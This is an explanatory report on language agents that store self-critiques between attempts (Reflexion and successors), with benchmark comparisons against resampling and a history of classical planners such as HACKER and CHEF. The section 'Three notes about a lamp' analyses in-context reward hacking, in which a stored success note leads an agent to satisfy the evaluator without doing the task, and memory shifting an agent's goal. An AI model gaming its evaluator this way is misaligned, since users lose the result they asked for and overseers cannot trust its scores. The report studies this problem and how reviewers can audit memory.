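# Stored self-critique in Reflexion-style language agents

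## Agents that write lessons from failure, and the question about their goals

A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, sees their results and continues until the task ends. The actions might be searches on a shopping site, edits to a code file, or typed commands that move a character around a simulated house. After a failed attempt, some language agents write a short account of what went wrong, store it, and read it before trying again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example of this practice, and later systems extended it to notes that an agent carries from one task to another.

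Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. After that, only the agent's stored notes change, so the method takes little compute and leaves a record that people can read. A recurring question in this report is whether stored lessons change only how an agent pursues its task or can also change what it pursues.

### The parts of an attempt

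An agent's backbone model is the language model inside it. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, after which the environment may return to its starting state, and a trajectory is the record of a trial. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a trajectory as a sequence that lists, for each step, the state of the environment ($s$), what the agent observes of it ($o$) and the action it takes ($a$), and that ends with the task's final state. The log a developer can save lacks the parts of the state that the agent never saw, and it often includes reasoning that the model wrote out between actions. *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving agents through stored instructions, keeps the explicit output of each step and leaves out hidden reasoning. A person or model diagnosing a failure later has only the log to work from.

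An evaluator is whatever scores the trial, such as a unit test, an answer key, a hand-written rule, a user's rating or another model. Its output can be a bare pass or fail, or a paragraph of criticism. In the setup described in Anthropic's announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the developer writes a rubric for success and a separate grader applies it without seeing the agent's reasoning. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines feedback as a function $R(s, a, g)$ of the state, the action and the goal $g$. Although this definition includes the goal, a real unit test contains only the checks that its author thought to write.

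### Why text changes behaviour when the weights do not

A model generates text from two sources, its weights and its context. The context window is the text the model can draw on while it generates, including what it has just produced. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the data the model trained on. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (word fragments), or roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Nothing from an earlier session is in the window unless software puts it there. With stored notes, the agent writes text in one session and the software inserts it at the start of another.

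The inserted text can change a language model's output without changing its weights, because the model computes the probability of each next token from all the text before it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the context comes close to changing the weights.

Their argument concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Inside it, an attention layer mixes information from the context into the representation of the current token, and a further layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output when some piece of text, say a stored note, is missing from the context, and let $a + \delta$ be its output when the note is present. With the note, the next layer computes $W(a + \delta)$. Now remove the note and change the weights instead, adding

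$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying out gives $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$, which is what the layer computed with the note in place. For that token, reading the note is therefore equivalent to running a slightly edited model without the note. Many edits would have this effect, and this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

The equivalence has limits. The computer never actually edits the weights. $\Delta W$ also depends on $a$, and therefore on the token the model is processing, so a note does not correspond to one fixed weight change for every input. The effect ends when the note leaves the context. The theorem applies to any text, sensible or not, so it explains how a note can affect a model with frozen weights but does not guarantee that the model will use a lesson well.

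### The policy as weights plus memory

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Ordinary training changes the policy by changing the model's weights. Shinn and colleagues define the policy more broadly, as the agent's memory together with a choice of model parameters. Gao and colleagues similarly define the policy parameters as the pair $(\psi, C)$, where $\psi$ is the underlying model and $C$ is the context, including prompt and memory.

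Putting these definitions together with the notation of Hu and colleagues, who treat the task specification $Q$ as a separate input, gives

$$\pi_{\theta, M}(a \mid o, Q) = p_{\theta}\big(a \mid Q,\; o,\; R(M, o, Q)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights, $M$ for everything in the agent's memory, and $R$ now for the retrieval step that picks out the part of $M$ relevant to the moment. If we replace $M$ with an edited memory $M'$ and leave $\theta$ alone, retrieval may return different text. If it does, and the model responds to the difference, then the same observation on the same task leads to different action probabilities, which means the agent has a different policy. Editing the memory is therefore one way to change the policy, and it is the main way left in an agent with frozen weights and a fixed program.

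Liu and colleagues build their method directly on this. Between rounds of tasks, the memory changes according to

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}\big(M_t, \{(\tau_i, z_i)\}\big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the record of one execution and $z_i$ is its evaluation. Model and program stay as they were. Both "ifs" in the previous paragraph still apply, though. A note that retrieval never returns has no effect, and neither does one that the model ignores.

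The formula keeps $Q$ separate from the memory, and Hu and colleagues hold it fixed within a task, so on paper the memory cannot change it. In a running system, however, both are text in the same context window. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, write the model's input as the task concatenated with whatever experience the agent has retrieved. Liu and colleagues likewise append their stored instructions to the original prompt. The model has to infer from wording and position which sentences set the task and which offer advice about it. A stored sentence that reads like part of the task may well function as part of it.

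### Raw and condensed experience

Memory stores differ in how much they process experience. Some keep raw experience, which is past trajectories or solutions as they happened. Others keep condensed experience, which is summaries, reflections or general lessons distilled from the raw material. Zhao and colleagues draw this distinction in nearly the same words, but their raw experience comes only from successful trajectories, while their condensed experience also draws on failures. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, defines raw storage without that restriction, as the set of past trajectories with one entry per execution. It treats reflection as a filter that puts critiques into the store instead of logs. It then adds a stage in which a system compresses many similar trajectories into one general pattern.

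Condensing a log into a lesson saves space in the context window, but it adds a judgement about why the agent failed, and that judgement may be wrong. For example, an agent might condense a forty-line log of a failed search through a house into "I should have looked on the desks first", an explanation that isn't in the log.

Stores also differ in which tasks they serve. Here, a reflection is an account of why a trial failed and what to do next time on the same task, while a lesson is a general statement that the agent stores for use on other tasks. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) illustrates the difference with two early systems. Reflexion uses feedback from failed attempts to improve later attempts at the same task, and ExpeL extracts insights from successes and failures across tasks. Gao and colleagues count Reflexion's method as learning within a task, even though the environment may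 reset between trials, because the problem stays the same. Learning between tasks is meant to improve expected performance on whatever tasks come next.

This difference in use matters for goals because a reflection is used with the same instruction and evaluator that produced it, while a lesson is used with new ones. The longer a store is kept, the more of its contents come from finished tasks, and some deployed stores are now kept for a long time. The "dreaming" feature in Anthropic's announcement is a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes, common workflows and shared preferences, and reorganises the memory accordingly.

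### Three notes about a lamp

One of the worked examples in *Reflexion* takes place in a text-based simulated house, where the agent's task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After a failed trial the agent writes a reflection that records where the lamp is and recommends finding the lamp before the mug. Suppose, going beyond that example, that an agent in the same house ends up with these notes:

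- **Location:** "The desk lamp is on desk 1."
- **Search:** "Look on open surfaces before opening drawers."
- **Success:** "The task is complete once the lamp is on."

The location note is a claim about the world, while the search note describes a method. Either can be wrong, or go out of date when the furniture moves. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of decay semantic drift when repeated summarising distorts facts, and procedural drift when an agent reinforces poor workflows. But neither note affects what the agent is supposed to achieve. If the agent gets a new task, the notes help or hinder it in pursuing the new goal.

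The success note is about the goal itself. If the evaluator in this house checks only whether the lamp is on, the note is an accurate guide to the score, and an agent that follows it will switch on the lamp and stop, leaving the mug on its shelf.

The intended objective is what the user or designer wants achieved, as opposed to what the evaluator measures. Here it is a mug examined under a light. Reward hacking means raising the evaluator's score without achieving the intended objective, and a shortcut is a way of scoring well that works because of a gap between the two. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the gap as

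$$\Delta(x, y) = r^{*}(x, y) - \tilde{r}(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the input or situation, $y$ is the model's output, $r^{*}$ is the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy that stands in for it. They trace the gap to compression. An evaluator reduces a rich aim to a few checks, so different behaviours receive the same score, and the cheaper behaviour tends to win. In the house, examining the mug under the lamp and merely switching on the lamp score equally well, and the second takes fewer steps.

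Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition under which it occurs only when optimising the proxy makes the true outcome worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, requires only that the measured objective improve through omissions or artifacts instead of through the intended outcome. The looser definition fits the lamp better, because switching it on does no harm but isn't the task.

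Much of this literature concerns training, where optimisation acts on the model's weights. In an agent with frozen weights, optimisation can act on the notes instead. The agent acts, receives a score, writes down what seemed to work, and acts again. Reward hacking is called in-context reward hacking when it develops through this kind of feedback in the model's input, with no change to its weights.

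Suppose the next task is to examine a book with the desk lamp, and the new evaluator checks for the book. The agent reads its success note, switches on the lamp and stops. This time doing so earns no score, and it isn't what the user asked for. This could be a shifted objective, where memory leads an agent to pursue an aim in place of the one its current task sets. A more mundane explanation is that the agent may still be trying to do the book task but have a false belief about what completes it. The two explanations call for different repairs, but one trial isn't enough to tell which is correct.

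An auditor also can't settle the matter by deleting every note that mentions success. Many such notes are legitimate, because users have standing preferences and want agents to remember them. Anthropic describes a writing service, Spiral, that scores each draft against editorial principles and a user's voice, both of which it pulls from memory. Spiral's memory supplies the evaluator's standard by design, which brings the agent closer to what the user wants. The stored instructions in Liu and colleagues' method are a borderline case. They are meant to be procedural, but they can cover how to formulate the final answer, and a rule about what an answer should look like is partly a rule about what counts as a good one. Raw experience can also carry a standard of success without stating it. A stored log that ends with the lamp on and a passing score sets the same example as the success note.

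If memory only improves competence, a new instruction is enough to reset the agent's aim. A bad note can make the agent worse at its new task but cannot give it a different one. If memory can shift the aim, someone also has to audit the memory itself, because the old notes remain in the context window alongside the new instruction. Lam and colleagues point out that an error in a static database affects a single retrieval, whereas errors in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting persist and accumulate.

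The notes are at least in plain language. Shinn and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people could monitor an agent's reflections for proper intent before it uses a tool. Developers who use Anthropic's dreaming feature can review changes to the memory before they take effect or let them go through automatically. A reviewer can check the location note by looking at desk 1 and the search note by trying it out, but to check the success note, they need to know what the user wanted the lamp for.

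## Running the Reflexion loop on one task

Reflexion has three components: an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model.

### The loop

The actor attempts the task. Shinn and colleagues built the actor on either ReAct prompting, in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which it writes out its reasoning and then answers. The evaluator takes the finished trajectory $\tau_t$ of trial $t$ and returns a score, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the reflections already in memory, and writes a new reflection. The software adds this reflection to the memory, resets the environment and starts the actor again.

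```
memory = []
for t = 1 to max_trials:
    reset the environment
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    score = evaluator(trajectory)
    if score is a pass:
        stop
    reflection = self_reflection(trajectory, score, memory)
    memory = last Ω entries of (memory + [reflection])
```

The cap Ω was usually between one and three because context windows in 2023 were small. It was three for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. With a cap of three, an agent starting its sixth trial has lost its first two reflections and may repeat the mistakes they described.

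The loop stops when the evaluator passes a trajectory or the trials run out. The evaluator's result therefore determines when the agent writes a note and when the task counts as finished, but the loop never checks that result against what the user wanted.

The memory $M$ in the earlier formula for an agent's policy now consists of the reflections from previous trials at this task. The record of the current trial starts empty each time, so the agent carries over only its reflections. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) built a variant that also reflects on successes and summarises old reflections instead of dropping them.

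Developers still build the loop in much the same way. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), the agent gets two trials. If the first fails, a separate Claude Sonnet model reads the whole trajectory and writes at most five sentences for the next attempt at the same task. It is instructed not to repeat earlier lessons. The software then adds the reflection to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. This may give the reflection more authority than intended, because it appears alongside the developer's own instructions.

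### The mug and the desk lamp, in full

The agent in Shinn and colleagues' example is in a bedroom with two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look. Its task is to examine a mug with the desk lamp. In the first trial, it plans to find a mug and then a lamp, and starts with the drawers. It eventually reaches desk 1, which holds both a mug and the lamp, and takes the mug.

The agent now only needs to switch on the lamp in front of it. Instead, it makes a new list of places where a lamp might be and tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, so nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. Its next thought is that it has found the lamp. It tries twice to use a lamp that isn't there, and the trial fails.

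The reflection has five sentences. The table paraphrases them and sorts them by kind.

| Sentence in the reflection | Kind | Use in another room |
|---|---|---|
| My plan was to find a mug, then find and use a lamp. | Plan, as carried out | None |
| The task is to examine the mug with the lamp. | Statement of the goal | Wrong if the task differs |
| I should have looked for the lamp first. | Plan | Perhaps, for other lamp tasks |
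| The lamp was on desk 1. | Fact about the room | Misleading if the lamp is elsewhere |
| Next time I will go to desk 1, find the lamp, then find the mug and examine it. | Plan, with the fact and goal built in | The order of steps at most |

In the second trial the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. But it still takes the mug first, and its written thoughts repeat the old plan of mug, then lamp. The first trial failed because the agent lost track of a lamp it had already seen, not because of the order of search, and the reflection doesn't mention that. Knowing to go to desk 1 helped the agent, but that knowledge applies only to this room.

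Therefore, only the advice to look for the lamp first might be useful elsewhere, and the second trial gives no evidence for it. The goal statement is harmless here because it repeats the instruction the agent receives anyway. But if a reflection restated the task and left out a condition, the agent would start the next trial with two different versions of the task in its context.

### The results of 2023

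The mug task comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household environments. Shinn and colleagues ran 134 of its tasks, using GPT-3 as the backbone model. ALFWorld indicates when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless, so they wrote a rule for ending hopeless attempts. The agent reflects and starts again if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, the agent with reflections solved 130 tasks. The comparison agent also started again whenever the rule fired, but wrote no reflection. The comparison agent stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, and the reported gain from reflection was 22 percentage points. The comparison is fairly strong because both agents had repeated chances.

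HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 of them, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the answer key, and the agent retried until it had failed three times in a row. One version of the agent received the relevant text and only had to reason about it, while the ReAct version had to search for the text.

| Agent | Backbone model | Baseline | With Reflexion |
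|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, text supplied | text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% |
| Chain of thought, text supplied | gpt-3.5-turbo | 57% | 71% |
| Chain of thought, text supplied | gpt-4 | 68% | 80% |
| ReAct, searches for text | text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% |
| ReAct, searches for text | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% |
| ReAct, searches for text | gpt-4 | 39% | 51% |

Some of this gain may come from the word "incorrect" and not from the reflection, because a failure signal on a question with two possible answers reveals the correct one. One of the printed examples asks which of two musicians has been in more bands. The agent names Pete Doherty and learns that this is wrong. On the second trial it counts seven bands for each man and names Jonny Craig, which is right.

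Shinn and colleagues tested whether reflection adds anything to a plain record of the last attempt. They gave the chain-of-thought agent its most recent trajectory, then added a reflection. The reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points beyond the gain from the trajectory alone.

Reflexion's best-known result is on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, where it solved 91.0% compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. The agent wrote up to six tests for each problem and revised its program when they failed. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, it scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%, because incorrect programs more often passed its tests. The baseline in both cases was a single attempt, so these figures don't separate the benefit of reflection from the benefit of trying again.

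### Two failures: exploration and diagnosis

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran 100 requests and stopped after four trials, because the agent with reflections showed no sign of improving and was not significantly better than ReAct alone. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration. The agent can see which actions are possible in ALFWorld, but in WebShop it has to think of a different search query, and the shop's search engine may handle an ambiguous query badly.

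The agent writes a reflection from the trajectory of a failed attempt, so the reflection contains information only about what the agent did and saw. If the right product never appeared in the search results, the trajectory contains little information about how to find it. The reflection may then recommend a better way to carry out the same poor plan.

The other failure was with a weak open model, starchat-beta, which scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues took this to mean that the ability to specify corrections emerges only in stronger models. Their HotpotQA results complicate this a little, since text-davinci-003 gained the most, not GPT-4.

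*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theory of why diagnosis matters. Finding the first wrong step narrows the search far more than ruling out one failed sequence of steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps with three options at each, which makes 59,049 possible sequences. Knowing only that one sequence failed leaves 59,048. Knowing that the first mistake came at step 2 lets the agent keep step 1 and change step 2, which leaves 13,122. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none, because an agent that blames step 5 instead keeps the bad second step and searches 486 sequences, none of which can succeed.

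Wrong diagnoses are easy to find, even when the agent later succeeds. In another of Shinn and colleagues' examples, the agent has to name a role played by an actor from the film *Grown-Ups*. It looks up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and answers incorrectly. In the reflection printed with the example, the agent writes that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had already done. In the second trial, it searched for Sam Kelly instead and succeeded.

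Newer models still have this problem. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on open-ended tasks and let them reflect and try again. Pass rates rose for every model, but 85% of 567 attempts after reflection repeated the original category of failure. Once, o4-mini, a reasoning model, mentioned the rule against copying existing test items while choosing an item that the rule prohibited. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, gained about 4 percentage points from reflection, compared with 11 for the others.

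In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), models had to reflect at intervals during a problem rather than between trials. Most reflections were boilerplate statements that everything was on track. Reflection changed the approach in one of 60 runs with a Qwen model, where it replaced one wrong answer with another, and in none of 60 runs with a Llama model. The samples are small, but they show that prompting a model to criticize its own work doesn't guarantee that it will.

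### Self-Refine keeps no lessons

Self-Refine, another method from 2023, improves a single output. The model writes a draft, criticises it against a stated aim, such as making a text more positive, and then rewrites it. It can repeat the last two steps, and the method needs no outside evaluator. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran it with three rounds, which takes seven model calls per question: one draft, three critiques and three rewrites.

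Reflexion discards the attempt and keeps the note, while Self-Refine keeps the draft and revises it. Revision suits an essay or a calculation, but in the bedroom task the agent can't rewrite actions it has already taken, so it needs a reset. Self-Refine also stores nothing for later trials, so its critiques can spoil the current output but can't influence another attempt.

### Reflection compared with trying again

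An agent that fails can also try again without any notes, which is called resampling. The next attempt may succeed because a language model's output is partly random. If an evaluator is available, the agent stops at the first attempt that passes. Otherwise, it can take the most common answer across several attempts, a method known as self-consistency. Reflection is worth the extra computation only if it works better than resampling, and that depends mainly on whether the agent gets reliable outside feedback.

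Without such feedback, resampling usually works better than Reflexion. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, gave several methods the same budget per question, at most 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, self-consistency matched or beat Reflexion, and Reflexion sometimes got worse as its budget grew.

Mirzaei repeated the comparison in 2026 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of math problems, counting every generated token. On the smallest model, Reflexion as published never retried, because the model marked all its answers correct, so Mirzaei also ran a version that always reflected and retried. For the same number of generated tokens, this version scored between 4.2 and 10.1 percentage points below self-consistency, and Self-Refine scored between 3.6 and 6.3 points below. The forced version did no better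 on the largest model. These models are tiny by current standards, but *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an advantage for independent attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open reasoning models, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

Real feedback changes the results for some models but not all. The programming version of Reflexion puts the failed program, the test results and the reflection into the next prompt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested this combination on 378 Python problems with small Qwen coding models and up to eight retries. The simplest alternative was to resend the original prompt.

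| Model size | Resampling | With reflection | Output tokens, resampling | Output tokens, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 63,000 | 345,000 |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 74.3% | 76,000 | 284,000 |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.8% | 49,000 | 122,000 |

Only the loss at 1.5 billion parameters is statistically significant, but reflection used more compute at every size. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. At the smallest size, retrying with test results seemed to gain 12.2 points over a single attempt, but it lost 6.1 points compared with resampling.

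Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring. With the failed program in context, 33% to 68% of a model's retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Writing a reflection weakened this effect but did not remove it. The penalty was also smaller for models whose first attempts were better, presumably because their failed programs needed only small repairs.

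That would predict better results for stronger models, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. In one condition, each new attempt started with a diagnosis of the last one, which is close to Reflexion with a cap of one. When the diagnosis could draw on test results, the models solved 87.1% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 82.0% for independent attempts. Without test results, the final revision was correct 69.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the model's own pick from five independent attempts. Both conditions had the same number of attempts, but writing the diagnoses took extra tokens.

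With a large budget of responses, informed retries can outperform independent attempts even for a small model. In *ReAPO* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base could make a second attempt after a verifier rejected its first. Independent attempts did slightly better at small budgets, but informed retries matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses.

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of Reflexion itself. It compares Reflexion with retrying without notes, using three recent models and six trials per task, with the same first trial for both methods. MiniWoB consists of small computer-control tasks such as filling in forms. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved.

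| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion did better in four of the six settings, although only the 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is clearly more than chance. That gain is striking because Shinn and colleagues had given up on WebShop. Evidently, reflection can help there. Again, the methods had the same number of trials but not the same number of tokens.

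Bai and colleagues also retested Reflexion on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o-mini. On HotpotQA, retrying without notes raised accuracy from 36% to 50% over five trials, while Reflexion ended at 49%. Shinn and colleagues had reported that their baselines never went on to solve a question they had failed on the first trial. On ALFWorld, Reflexion solved 76.1% of tasks in six trials and plain retrying solved 74.6%, a far smaller difference than in 2023. Reflexion solved 15 tasks that retrying missed but failed 13 that retrying solved.

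This suggests giving the agent its reflections before some trials but not others. When it saw them before about three-quarters of its later trials, it solved 81.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, though the sample is too small to be sure that this schedule is better. Bai and colleagues then built a scheduler, VEX², that has a language model divide the remaining trials among competing explanations of the failure. In one case, after the agent failed to buy make-up in the right shade, VEX² assigned three trials to looking for a different product, two to rechecking the current product's options and none to repeating the purchase, and the next trial succeeded. VEX² scored 1.6 to 17 points higher than plain retrying across all six settings.

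Showing an agent its reflections seems to reduce repetition, unlike showing it the failed program. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, agents exactly repeated an earlier action sequence in 10.9% of later ALFWorld trials when they saw their reflections, compared with 37.6% without them. Verma found more repetition when the prompt contained the failed program. The studies used different tasks and models, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that a reflection describes the failed attempt without giving the model text to copy.

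Reflecting in the middle of a trial is less promising. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, added it to a ReAct agent that controlled household devices, with no reset between attempts. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On commands involving several devices, reflection changed scores by about one point at most, usually downwards. On 25 tasks about recovering from failures such as power cuts, the changes were larger but went in both directions. The score for gpt-oss-120b rose from 42.3 to 47.1, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 46.6 to 41.1. With so few tasks, either change could be due to chance.

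Recent frontier models can still benefit from notes on a task they have attempted before. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol controlled a robot and reflected on its results over three rounds. Each round used new starting conditions, and the agent attempted each one with and without its stored guidance. On the 17 tasks where it had been weakest, with ten episodes per task, guidance produced a net gain of 18 successful episodes in the first round, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. Easier starting conditions can't explain the gain, but the experiment doesn't show whether using the reflection tokens for extra attempts would have achieved more. The comparisons that equalised token use tested small or older models, so the answer is still unknown for the strongest current models.

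## Finding the cause of a failure: methods from classical AI

A Reflexion agent diagnoses a failure, chooses a remedy and records both in one piece of free text. From the early 1970s, AI researchers built planning programs that made these decisions in separate steps, using explicit rules. The programs worked only in very small artificial worlds, but they make it easier to see the choices that a written reflection tends to blur: what to blame, how to repair the plan, and what description to file the result under.

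### HACKER and the blocks world

*A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) described HACKER, a problem-solving program that improved with practice. HACKER kept a library of procedures, indexed by the type of problem they solved, and wrote a new procedure when none applied. Its world was a table with blocks and a hand that could lift one block at a time.

A user gives HACKER a goal as a formula, such as `(ACHIEVE (ON A B))`, which means that block A should be on block B. If block C is on A, HACKER's procedure calls the basic operation for moving a block, which fails and returns an error message that identifies the unmet prerequisite. The procedure also contains comments that state what each step needs. HACKER checks these comments against the state of the blocks, finds the false one and writes code to make it true. *Progress Report* (Sussman, January 1973) showed that this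 single failure leads HACKER to produce a general routine for clearing any block, including one with a whole stack on top of it.

A different error arises when the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, HACKER assumes that it can pursue subgoals in any order. It puts A on B and marks that fact as protected. To put B on C it must first clear B, which would mean moving A, so the attempt stops with a protection violation. HACKER then looks back through the chain of calls for a choice that would have avoided the conflict. There is none, because the hand can never lift B with A on top, so HACKER swaps the two steps and builds the tower from the bottom. (Sussman had worked out this part of the program in January but not yet coded it.)

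The type of error therefore guides the repair. A missing prerequisite calls for an extra step, while a protection violation may call for reordering the steps. HACKER also stores a critic, a check that it applies to later plans. According to *Toward a Richer Language for Describing Software Errors* (Levitin, 1985), the critic from the tower problem checks later plans for subgoals that interfere in the same way, whichever blocks they involve. HACKER has no critic for any other kind of error until that error has occurred once. A critic serves the same purpose as a lesson, but HACKER runs it as code, whereas a language model may ignore a lesson it reads.

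### Failures of expectation

While HACKER repairs faults in a procedure, Roger Schank's book *Dynamic Memory* (1982) considers what a failure reveals about the knowledge behind a plan. In his theory, people learn when something unexpected happens, and the surprise reminds them of earlier episodes.

*Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986) gives the example of someone who gets wet fetching a newspaper in the rain. This is a planning failure because the person wanted to stay dry, and the remedy is a better plan, perhaps one that includes an umbrella. It is also an expectation failure because the person didn't foresee getting wet, and the remedy is a new belief about going out in the rain. Someone who fixes only the newspaper plan may still get wet walking to the mailbox in the rain.

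Schank's theory also led to a way of organising memory, which Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe in their survey *Case-Based Reasoning*. The memory groups similar episodes under a generalised episode, which holds the features they share and indexes each episode by the features that set it apart. When the program stores a new episode under the same index as an old one, it creates another generalised episode from what the two have in common. The specific episodes stay in memory, so someone who doubts a generalisation can check it against them, which isn't possible if an agent keeps only its condensed lessons.

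### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

Hammond's program CHEF creates Szechwan recipes by adapting old ones. When asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, it retrieves a recipe for beef with green beans and substitutes broccoli for the beans. Hammond wanted such changes to be as small as possible, because each one may upset a balance that made the old recipe work.

CHEF then runs the recipe in a simulator, which applies rules about what happens to food as it cooks. The result is a table of tastes and textures, which CHEF compares with the goals for the dish. The beef is tender, but the broccoli is soggy when it should be crisp. CHEF traces the problem to 4.8 teaspoons of liquid that the beef releases into the pan while the two fry together. One possible repair is to remove the liquid continuously during frying, but CHEF has no step that does this. It ends up changing the recipe so that the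 beef and broccoli are fried separately and combined afterwards.

CHEF files the new recipe under the goals it satisfies and the problem it avoids. It also links the problem to the features that predict it, here meat and a crisp vegetable in the same stir-fry. When someone later asks for chicken with snow peas, these features trigger a warning, and CHEF starts from the beef and broccoli recipe. Hammond (1986) called this approach "anticipate and avoid" in a companion paper, *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, and contrasted it with the "create and debug" approach of existing planners. In his thesis, he counted HACKER among the "create and debug" planners, although its critics also anticipate problems to some extent.

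Another of CHEF's failures shows more clearly how it chooses between repairs. CHEF adapts a recipe for vanilla soufflé by adding pulped strawberries, and the soufflé falls. It then works through seven questions, following the links that the simulator recorded between steps and their results.

| Question | CHEF's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the failure? | The batter has not risen. |
| What state was preferred? | Risen batter |
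| Which step was meant to achieve it? | Baking for 25 minutes |
| What conditions led to the failure? | Too much thin liquid for the amount of whipped egg |
| What caused those conditions? | Pulping the strawberries, which released 2.4 teaspoons of liquid |
| Do the conditions serve any goal? | No, the liquid is only a side effect. |
| What goals does the step that caused them serve? | The dish tastes like berries. |

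The answers to the last two questions limit what CHEF may change. It can remove the liquid, because nobody wanted it, but if it drops the pulping step, it has to find another source of berry flavour.

Together, the answers match a general category of problem, in which a side effect of one step upsets a balance that a later step needs. This category has five repair strategies, each of which would break the causal chain at a different point. CHEF looks for a specific repair under each strategy and finds four: replace the pulped fruit with strawberry preserves, drain the fruit, mix in more flour, or use more egg white. It finds no alternative to baking. Rules of thumb then favour extra egg white, because increasing an ingredient is less likely to cause new trouble than removing, replacing or introducing something.

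CHEF simulates each repaired recipe, because a repair can cause another failure. In a recipe for fish with peanuts, it removed an iodine taste by marinating the fish in rice wine, which made the fish soggy. Its causal record showed that the marinade was preventing the iodine taste, so CHEF replaced the marinade with crushed ginger rather than just deleting it.

These diagnoses are reliable because the simulator's rules produce the failure and leave a trace from which CHEF reads the explanation. This is rarely true elsewhere. Hammond treats the simulator as CHEF's equivalent of the real world, while Aamodt and Plaza call it an internal model that CHEF assumes to be good enough. Either way, CHEF never tests the rules against real cooking. If the rules about strawberries were wrong, CHEF would correctly explain why a simulated soufflé failed but learn the wrong lesson about real ones.

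### The case-based cycle and the cost of remembering

CHEF is an example of case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. Aamodt and Plaza divide the process into four steps:

- **Retrieve** the most similar past case or cases.
- **Reuse** what they contain to propose a solution.
- **Revise** the solution by testing it and repairing any faults.
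- **Retain** whatever is likely to help with future problems.

The test in the revision step usually happens outside the program and may be slow. A medical treatment, for example, can take months to succeed or fail. Aamodt and Plaza allow a program to store the case in the meantime if it marks the case as not yet evaluated. A Reflexion agent stores its untested advice without this mark.

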